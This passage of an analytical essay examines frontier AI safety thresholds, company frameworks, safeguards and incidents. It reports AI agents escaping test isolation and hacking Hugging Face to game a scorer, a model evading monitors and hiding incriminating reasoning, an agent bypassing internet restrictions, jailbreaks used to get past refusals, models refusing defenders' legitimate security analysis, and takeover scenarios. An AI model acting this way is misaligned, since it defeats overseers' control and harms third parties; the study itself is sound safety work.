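The two definitions correspond to the same amount of extra progress, but some companies would meet only one of them. A company that permanently doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold after a year but never meet the proposed one. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical pace, is far below the proposed threshold. The proposal is plausible as a minimum that every company could accept, but it would trigger later than Anthropic's own policy did.

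### What the frameworks commit companies to

Comparable thresholds would help little if companies could ignore them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

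Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, without specifying who decides. Such wording leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to show afterwards that it broke a promise.

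However, the scores rate only written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework might still behave carefully. The scores also predate the 2026 rewrites of the frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The suspicion that companies overstate danger

A company might exaggerate what its model can do because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. In cybersecurity, the dangerous capability is also a selling point, since defenders want a model that finds flaws before criminals do. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security staff that OpenAI promoted as "more permissive and more capable". In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's new model as the company's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". The headline of Constantin (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings,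 and cyber defenders get it first*, mentions both the model's top ranking and its restricted access.

Companies might also hope that fear leads to rules that suit them, such as requirements for expensive tests that only large developers can afford. This motive is hard to test for, because a company that sincerely believed in the danger might ask for the same rules.

A restriction suggests sincerity only if the company gives up more than the publicity is worth. Google's restriction on Carbon probably fails this test, since *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access 13 days later. Anthropic gave up more in April when it limited Mythos Preview to chosen technology and security companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the first AI company to do this with a new model. It lost sales to everyone else, though it also gained a great deal of attention.

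OpenAI's measures in August look much too expensive to have been done for publicity. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays" from the stricter security. But OpenAI was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so the pause is weaker evidence about Astra's rating than about how seriously the company took its security problems.

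Outside tests are the strongest evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated its model's capabilities. If it had, testers should have found a weaker model. In September, Irregular did find somewhat less capability than OpenAI had, but the UK institute later supported the Critical rating. OpenAI's announcement went slightly beyond the evidence published at the time, but it turned out to be right.

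### The suspicion that companies understate danger

If a company finds that its model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay the release, add filters that annoy customers or, at OpenAI's Critical level, stop development. Companies therefore have an incentive to find that their models are just below the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affects safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments for such models, while advertising the model's lead on benchmarks. This shows that Google was willing to launch before outsiders could check the model's safety results, though not that it was hiding a bad one.

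However, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, even though both findings brought new obligations. A company determined to understate danger would have found a way to avoid such a finding. Anthropic's announcement is ambiguous evidence, though, because investors may regard faster research as good news.

The table sets out what each suspicion predicts.

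| Evidence | If companies overstate | If companies understate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delays and lost sales | Short and well publicised | Rare | Brief for Gemini 4 Carbon, costly at OpenAI in August |
| Outside testers | Find less than the company did | Find more | The UK institute supported OpenAI's rating, and METR found Anthropic's case on misalignment too weak |
| Rewritten thresholds | Become easier to reach | Become harder to reach as models approach | Anthropic's became harder, Google DeepMind's changes point both ways |

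No single suspicion fits all of these decisions, probably because companies' incentives differ between thresholds. Strong cyber skills attract customers and faster research attracts investors, but few people would buy a model that might sabotage its owner. We would therefore expect companies to exaggerate mainly about cybersecurity and AI research, and to be too reassuring mainly about sabotage. METR's October review of Anthropic's argument fits the prediction about sabotage. Biology is less clear. The labels there went beyond the evidence, but caution explains them better than self-promotion does, because a company gains little from advertising help with weapons.

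### Thresholds that change as models approach

Developers wrote many thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, so some revision is inevitable. But a company could make the same edit to correct a bad definition or to avoid an unwelcome result.

Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 is the hardest case. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help with new weapons under a literal reading of the threshold. It added that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. Anterola and colleagues quote these passages. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the problem before it changed the definition. But models had arguably met the threshold as written, and the company alone decided that the wording was wrong.

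Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 had a separate set of critical levels for misalignment, which version 3.1 replaced with the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model may reach the new level sooner, but the company then needs only a risk assessment, not the full safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) that a critical level requires. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, finds that the update also raised the security standard for misuse. Version 3.1 was the first version that Google DeepMind published without a press release.

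When a company changes a threshold, a simple remedy would be to judge its next model under both the old and the new wording. If the model is below both thresholds, the change made no difference to that decision. If it is above the old one but below the new one, readers can see that the revision changed the result and decide whether the company's reasons are good enough. Stelling and colleagues recommend the more modest step of publishing a log of changes with a justification for each.

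### What outside evaluators can and cannot check

Outsiders are best at checking what a model can do. SecureBio can give it questions about viruses, and Irregular can test it on real software. The UK AI Security Institute has the further advantage of testing many companies' models, because results from one set of tests can rank those models even when the companies' labels can't. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests going back to November 2023 and finds that the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks models completed rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

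Safeguards are harder to check from outside. The UK institute switched them off for its network tests of Astra. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know about a restricted release:

- how often identity checks accept an impostor;
- how often users get past the filters or the monitoring;
- how often criminals take over a legitimate customer's account;
- how well the company protects the weights.

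The company holds much of this information, and some of it may not exist. A good score on a capability test can't replace it.

For AI research and sabotage, even the basic evidence is private. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how fast its staff work or read its internal logs without permission. METR has had more of this access than anyone else outside the company, but the public sees only part of what METR sees. The arrangement began when Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review its first sabotage report as a "pilot of a potential future accountability process", before its policy required such a report. The reviews of 2026 matter much more, but Anthropic still chooses what to show and what to redact.

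An evaluator also cannot make a company act. Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with, but it decides for itself whether that has happened. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but not for failing to meet a threshold common to all developers. A company with vague commitments therefore runs less legal risk than one with precise commitments.

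## How a crossed threshold relates to actual danger

A crossed threshold would describe only what a model can do, even if every company used the same definitions and outsiders could check every test. For that ability to cause harm, a person has to try to use it, or the model has to do something harmful by itself. A person who tries must have access to the model, the safeguards must fail, and the target's defences must be too weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. Those are important, but the danger also depends on how many people try and how well their targets defend themselves.

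### A formula for added harm

A variant of Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm puts these conditions together:

added harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × share of attempts that safeguards miss × damage per success

The target's defences affect the chance of success, and limits on who can use the model count as safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it. Without safeguards, the model adds an average of 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 successes a year. If safeguards keep nine in ten of the groups from getting the model's help, it adds 0.008. If each success would kill 10,000 people, the safeguards cut the expected additional deaths from 800 a year to 80.

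| | Successes per year | One success about every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 0.020 | 50 years |
| Model without safeguards | 0.100 | 10 years |
| Model with safeguards | 0.028 | 36 years |

The formula assumes that groups blocked from using the model continue without it, with their original 0.1% chance of success. If half of them switched to an equally capable model without safeguards, 55% of all attempts would get help, and the added number of successes would be 0.044 instead of 0.008. So one company's safeguards reduce the danger much less if another company offers an equally capable model without them.

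The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but an easier task might tempt more people to try. If attempts doubled to 40 and there were no safeguards, the model would add 0.18 successes a year, more than twice as many as before.

None of the four numbers is well known. Biology offers almost no past attacks to learn from, and the only randomised laboratory trial of uplift tested models from 2025. A biological attack could cause anything from a handful of deaths to a pandemic. In cybersecurity, attempts are easier to count, but most do little damage, so the total damage depends heavily on a few extreme cases. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack through widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

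Errors in the four numbers multiply, so if each were three times too high, the result would be 81 times too high. The formula is therefore not much use for predicting how many people a model will kill, but it is still good for comparisons. For example, safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts remove 90% of the added harm whatever the other three numbers are.

### The safeguards on Astra and Claude Fable

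OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around both malicious users and harmful actions by the model that nobody authorised. To stop malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added monitors that can block an answer. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model assesses whether the answer is too dangerous. In some higher-risk cases, another system monitors patterns inside Astra and pauses an answer partway through. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering these checks.

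OpenAI runs a separate monitor to catch unauthorised actions when Astra uses tools for customers. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can usually pause or end the task. But it runs alongside the work and doesn't approve each step, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Vetted users get much more help. In OpenAI's tests of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for security staff who have passed checks. A criminal who took over a member's account would gain the same access, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

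Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic includes copying because the copy might lack safeguards. It also keeps business customers' conversations for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests.

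### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI tested Astra on prompts written to get around refusal training, with the other safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 98.2% of the most severe biology prompts, while Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model has learned to resist more than just known attacks.

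The 91.5% refusal rate is for single prompts, while the nine in ten in the worked example is for whole attempts, which can involve many prompts. If each prompt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten prompts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But someone who needed five different dangerous answers, with one try at each, would get all five less than once in 200,000 times. OpenAI relies partly on this second effect in biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated help at several stages.

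Requests are not independent, though. A universal jailbreak is a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request, so a person who gets one dangerous answer with it can get the rest too. The UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent.

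Newer models have resisted jailbreaks better. Outside hackers, offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company then added protections against them. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use one at scale.

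SecureBio's biology tests with the safeguards on were less reassuring. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Its answers to the other 17.1% may not all be dangerous, since some reveal much more than others.

How much safeguards reduce the danger also depends on who can bypass them. A novice who needs help with basic biology may be bad at jailbreaking models, so safeguards could work especially well against the people the early biology thresholds are about. Skilled hackers are more likely to bypass them, but they need the model less. Safeguards lose their advantage against novices if a skilled person publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy.

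#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak is dangerous only if the user gains something from it. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

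Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In terms of the formula, the safeguard had missed something, but the rise in the chance of success was close to zero. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had an obvious interest in getting the models back on sale. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also says that US government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

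The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they unlock it for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Under this scheme, the Amazon finding would probably get a low score.

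### The 2025 espionage campaign

All the conditions for harm were present in the clearest public case of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed that hackers had used Claude to break into organisations around the world. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to get into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safety training by claiming to be a security firm testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work by itself.

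The group breached only a small number of the targets, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025). Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The safeguards therefore failed at first, but a later layer limited the damage.

The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the labour Claude did, not how much it improved the hackers' chances. State hackers could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Claude may have helped mainly by letting a small staff attack many targets at once, which would increase the number of attempts more than each attempt's chance of success.

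OpenAI did not treat any of its models as High in cybersecurity until three months later. Real harm can therefore come from models that their developers have not classified as crossing a threshold, if capable people use them and the safeguards fail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, with no malicious person involved. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym's hacking exercises, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

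According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 server processes, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines, reached login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When the company's security team tried to investigate with AI models, safeguards meant to stop hackers caused the models to refuse to analyse the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

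Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation. He concluded that the AI "wasn't trying to break things". The harm stayed fairly small partly because of the models' propensity, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do. Someone who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with the same access.

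#### Scale and motive

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing a single agent could understate what a large group can do.

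Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI, 22% of the exercises had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the ones that the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

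Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. OpenAI says the agents were attempting to find or steal the solutions. On either account, they were trying to get a good score, not to harm Hugging Face. A forecast that counted only malicious people would have predicted no attempts.

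The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The numbers of agents and messages seem solid. The finding about motive is less certain because it depends on interpreting the models' written reasoning.

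#### Whether OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it

In September, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time "would have prevented" the incident. Its earlier technical report makes the weaker claim that they would have detected it, and gives three reasons:

- The filters would have flagged the models' answers to the hacking exercises as unsafe.
- In early experiments, the standard instructions and software around its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the previous rate.
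- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run that OpenAI checked.

OpenAI is probably right about this incident, because a customer who submitted the same exercises would have triggered the filters early on. But this reasoning hardly applies to agents doing innocent work. In May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to get around its internet restrictions. A filter for hacking requests would not be expected to block a spreadsheet task, so any protection would have had to come from the other two measures.

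Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. METR did not assess OpenAI's claim because its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

More importantly, the ordinary safeguards were missing. Companies have to switch some of them off to measure what a model can do, so safeguards can miss very few attempts by customers but nearly all attempts in a test. Other companies had similar accidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that a Meta model in development hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. Claude's unauthorised break-ins also happened during tests.

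OpenAI has since tried to change what its models tend to do. It built a simulation with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may sometimes detect that it is being tested. It is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

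### Crossed thresholds without a catastrophe

Anthropic first treated a model as having crossed a biology threshold in May 2025. In the year and a half since, nobody has publicly traced thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to a frontier model. A sceptic could argue that the companies must have set their thresholds too low, because models with dangerous abilities would have led to a catastrophe by now.

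The strength of this argument depends on how much harm we should have expected. In the worked example, a model with no safeguards adds an average of 0.08 catastrophes a year, so the chance of seeing no added catastrophe in 18 months would still be about 89%. Someone who began with even odds that the model was this dangerous, rather than harmless, should lower the probability only from 50% to 47%. Halving the odds would take almost nine years without an added catastrophe.

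The argument is stronger in cybersecurity because people attack computers all the time. With 2,000 serious attempts a year instead of 20, the same model would add eight catastrophes a year, and even one year without a catastrophe would show that some of the numbers were badly wrong. There has been no catastrophe since February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High. That is decent evidence that such models, with their safeguards on, do not let ordinary criminals cause one easily. It is much weaker evidence about Astra, which has been out for only three months.

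There are three natural replies to the sceptic: the safeguards worked, few people have tried, or too little time has passed. These make different predictions:

| Explanation | Companies' records of misuse | If equally capable models appear without safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thresholds are too low | People who get past safeguards gain little | Little change, even after many years |
| Safeguards worked | Many serious attempts, most of them blocked | Harm rises fairly soon |
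| Attempts are rare | Very few serious attempts, blocked or not | Harm stays rare but could come in any year |
| Too little time has passed | Some serious attempts still in progress | Harm appears after a delay, as people learn to use the models |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the reply that safeguards matter, since it happened where OpenAI had switched them off. The espionage campaign fits less well, because the hackers got past Claude's safeguards and still breached only a few targets. The reply is also too easy for a company to make, since it could be used to defend a threshold set at any level. It would be more convincing if companies published how many serious attempts they had blocked and what those attempts were meant to achieve.

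A shortage of people attempting misuse is a plausible explanation in biology but a poor one in cybersecurity. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 numbered group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The labels suggest that many people are trying to misuse Claude for some purpose, though they don't measure how serious each case was.

I think AI has led to so little biological harm mostly because a weapon could take years to make and very few people want one. The best evidence that the early biology thresholds were too low is the laboratory trial in which 2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. That evidence would be just as strong if there had been more harm.

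Smaller incidents are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. The agents did little lasting damage, but mainly because they were trying to get a better score. The next group of agents or hackers may have a more harmful goal.

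The sceptic also overlooks that the thresholds are meant as early warnings, which models should cross before serious harm occurs. We would expect a year and a half without serious harm whether the thresholds were at the right level or too low.

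## Whether today's models are objects of concern in themselves or proxies

Someone who tests Astra might want to know what Astra will do, or what a much more powerful model would do. For years, people who worked on AI safety mostly wanted to learn about more powerful models, because they didn't expect the existing ones to do much damage. Some models have now crossed thresholds, so that expectation needs to be reconsidered.

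### Two definitions

A proxy is a model that researchers study to learn about a different, more dangerous system. A model is a direct object of concern if it could itself cause the severe harm in question, either because people use it for a harmful purpose or because it acts in harmful ways that nobody asked for.

The same model can be a proxy, because people study it to learn about more dangerous ones, and an object of concern in itself, because it could cause harm. Similarly, a virologist might study a dangerous strain of flu to learn how a worse one would spread, and would still wear a mask to avoid catching it.

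The word "could" needs a limit, since almost any tool could contribute to a disaster by bad luck. A reasonable limit is to count a model as a direct object of concern if it would pose a realistic risk of severe harm without safeguards that someone has to maintain. A model behind good filters still counts, because the risk returns if the filters fail. The answer also depends on the harm, so the same model might be a direct object of concern for cyberattacks but only a proxy when the worry is that AI systems will take control from people.

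### Why safety researchers wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company to exist. Anthropic gave four reasons why smaller models would not be enough:

- The most serious problems might appear only in models close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
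- Researchers need to see how problems and safety methods change as models grow.
- If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

In each case, the current model matters because of what it shows about later ones. Anthropic argued that a frontier model is a better proxy than a small one because it is closer to the systems people worry about. *The Checklist*, a later essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed, similarly describes the present as a time of preparation for "high-stakes concerns that are yet to arise in full".

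Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Critics in the forum discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* thought this was a good reason not to join the AI race. One also objected that Anthropic relied too much on experiments, arguing that a developer should be able to explain in advance why a safety method will work, rather than infer this from past successes.

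Anthropic's own essay contains the best support for that objection. In its most pessimistic scenarios, AI might look easy to make safe until it becomes very powerful. Experiments on today's models would then be falsely reassuring, and better access to frontier models would not correct the mistake until it was too late.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tested the access argument on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. An AI model judged how much the central result of each depended on frontier models, and could score 477 of them.

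| Role of frontier models | All scored work | Most cited quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The central result needed one | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Weaker models, or none, were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |

This is good evidence against the claim that safety research in general needs the newest models, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need AI progress. A 2025 paper about a model that led the field in 2023 counts as not needing the newest models, but nobody could have written it in 2021. The data also leave out any papers that most researchers couldn't write because the problem shows up only in unreleased models.

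The need for strong models also varied by field. It was highest in research on controlling and monitoring models, where 8.9% of results required a frontier model. Researchers can't easily learn whether a monitor can catch a clever model by testing it on one too weak to hide anything. In interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, 86.5% of the work did not depend on stronger models.

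In November 2025, many people at the companies still thought the main danger lay in the future. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about later ones. But he was judging the models' aims, and a model with good aims can still help a criminal who lies to it, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

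### From crossed thresholds to direct concern

The argument that some current models are more than proxies has three premises:

1. A capability threshold marks the point where a model without safeguards could cause severe harm.
2. Some models have reached such a threshold.
3. A model that could cause severe harm without safeguards is a direct object of concern.

If all three are true, some of today's models are direct objects of concern. Anthropic's proposals to governments now reflect a similar concern. The framework for new laws it published in June covers harms that are severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term" (Anthropic, 2026).

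#### Early thresholds and precautionary crossings

The first premise is false for some thresholds, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because companies set them early on purpose. A company that doubles its pace of research has not harmed anyone by doing so, and it still has some time to prepare for what comes next.

But the argument needs only one threshold for which the premise is true. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is the best candidate, because it describes the main ability that OpenAI's worst scenarios require. How much damage such a model would do against defenders who fight back is still uncertain, so even here the premise supports only the claim that the model could bring about those scenarios.

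The second premise has a different problem because the crossings in biology were largely precautionary. Counting every announcement as a crossing would greatly overstate how many models are dangerous.

There is positive evidence of Astra's cyber abilities, however, so the premise doesn't depend on biology. A model that might have crossed a biology threshold is accurately described as "possibly a direct object of concern", and the companies' biology labels would be clearer with that wording.

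#### Misuse and the model's own aims

Most of the thresholds that models may have crossed concern misuse. Whether Astra can break into a browser doesn't show whether it would try to without being asked. A critic might say that the real concern is the criminal who uses the model, and that the model is only a tool.

The third premise still holds because the definition of a direct object of concern covers how a model is used as well as how it behaves. People regulate explosives, for example, without believing that explosives have aims. AI agents also differ from tools because they can cause harm without a person intending it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a good score, with no criminal involved. An ability that a company measures out of concern about misuse can therefore become dangerous through the model's own conduct.

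When a model crosses a cybersecurity threshold, its developer has reason to build filters, check customers and protect the weights. But the critic is right that the crossing is not evidence that the model would deceive its developer. Researchers have to study that question separately.

#### Harm on a much smaller scale than takeover

Many people came to AI safety because they feared AI might take control from humanity or kill everyone. They see a cyberattack that costs hundreds of billions of dollars as terrible but a different class of problem, so for them Astra is still mainly a proxy.

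Rough arithmetic supports them. In the previous section's worked example, a model without safeguards added 800 expected deaths a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, and that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing a billion people. That comes to 50 million expected deaths, about 60,000 times as many. Even if the 10% were a thousand times too high, takeover would still account for about 60 times as many expected deaths as the model in the example.

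This is a strong argument about priorities, and it may well be right that most safety researchers should work on future systems. But it doesn't show that Astra is safe without safeguards. The largest risk also isn't necessarily the one that a given effort reduces most. OpenAI can measure within weeks whether a new filter stops attacks, but nobody knows how much a year of research today lowers the chance of a takeover.

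### Five cases

GPT-4 was the most capable public model for much of 2023, but where severe harm was concerned, it was almost purely a proxy for later models. In OpenAI's trial with biologists and students, it did not improve performance on written tasks related to biological threats by a statistically significant amount. It could help people write scams or give someone bad medical advice, but those harms fall far short of thousands of deaths. Its testers learned more about how to test later models than about any disaster GPT-4 might cause.

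A small model that researchers train to misbehave is a proxy by design. Researchers call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In the 2023 forum discussion, an Anthropic researcher listed model organisms of deception among the team's projects. A tiny model that lies in such an experiment harms no one outside the laboratory. Because the researchers put the fault there themselves, they can learn how to detect or remove it, but not how likely it is to arise in ordinary training. A very capable model trained to misbehave would be an object of concern in itself as well as a proxy.

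Even with its public safeguards, Astra is a concern in itself because it could be used for cyberattacks. The safeguards reduce the risk a lot, but only while OpenAI maintains them, catches new jailbreaks and prevents theft of the weights. OpenAI's staff can also study Astra to prepare for its successors.

The version of Astra used inside OpenAI has the same weights as the one customers use, but it calls for more concern because it has fewer safeguards. Inside the company, an engineer running a test is the person most likely to set off an accident, and the model has more opportunity for sabotage than in a customer's chat window. Anthropic recognises this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which aims to prevent dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" as well as through its products.

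The last case is a capable model with no network access. It can't attack outside computers while the isolation holds, but that protection is not very reliable. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude both reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated. Isolation also does little to reduce biological risk, since a person can copy an answer from a screen. It does not rule out sabotage either, because staff rely on the model's reports and the code it writes outside the isolated system.

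### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | Are the strongest current models direct objects? | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Whether an attack would succeed against active defenders |
| Known biological weapons | Possibly | How much help a novice gets in a real laboratory |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | Yes, at low risk | Whether anyone would notice |
| Takeover | No, mainly proxies | How soon they help to build something that could |

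The evidence on cyberattacks is about today's models themselves. Testers watched Astra break into real products, so nobody has to extrapolate from a weaker system to know it can.

Biology is less settled, partly because researchers rely on proxies there too. Using the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models to judge a late-2026 model treats the older models as stand-ins for a more capable one. Safety researchers make the same kind of inference when they study today's models to learn about superintelligence. The gap in capability is much smaller in the biology case, but the inference still leaves the main question open.

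Sabotage fits the definition of a direct object of concern in an unusual way, because a current model would commit the sabotage but a later one might cause the catastrophe. The current model would be too weak to cause the catastrophe alone, but its conduct would still be part of the cause. Anthropic says this threat applies to some of its current models, though both it and METR rate the risk as low.

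#### Takeover within three years

The most prominent recent warning is about AI takeover. It comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and no person can stop them. He thinks the chance of this is about even if development continues as fast as possible.

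In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, somebody would build superintelligence within the year. His main short-term worry was that AI would increasingly automate its own development and so improve very quickly (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

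Christiano's warning is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Today's models matter to it as evidence and because they help build the dangerous systems. A model that helps build its successor is more than a proxy, but the successor would be the one to take over, and people could still decide not to build it.

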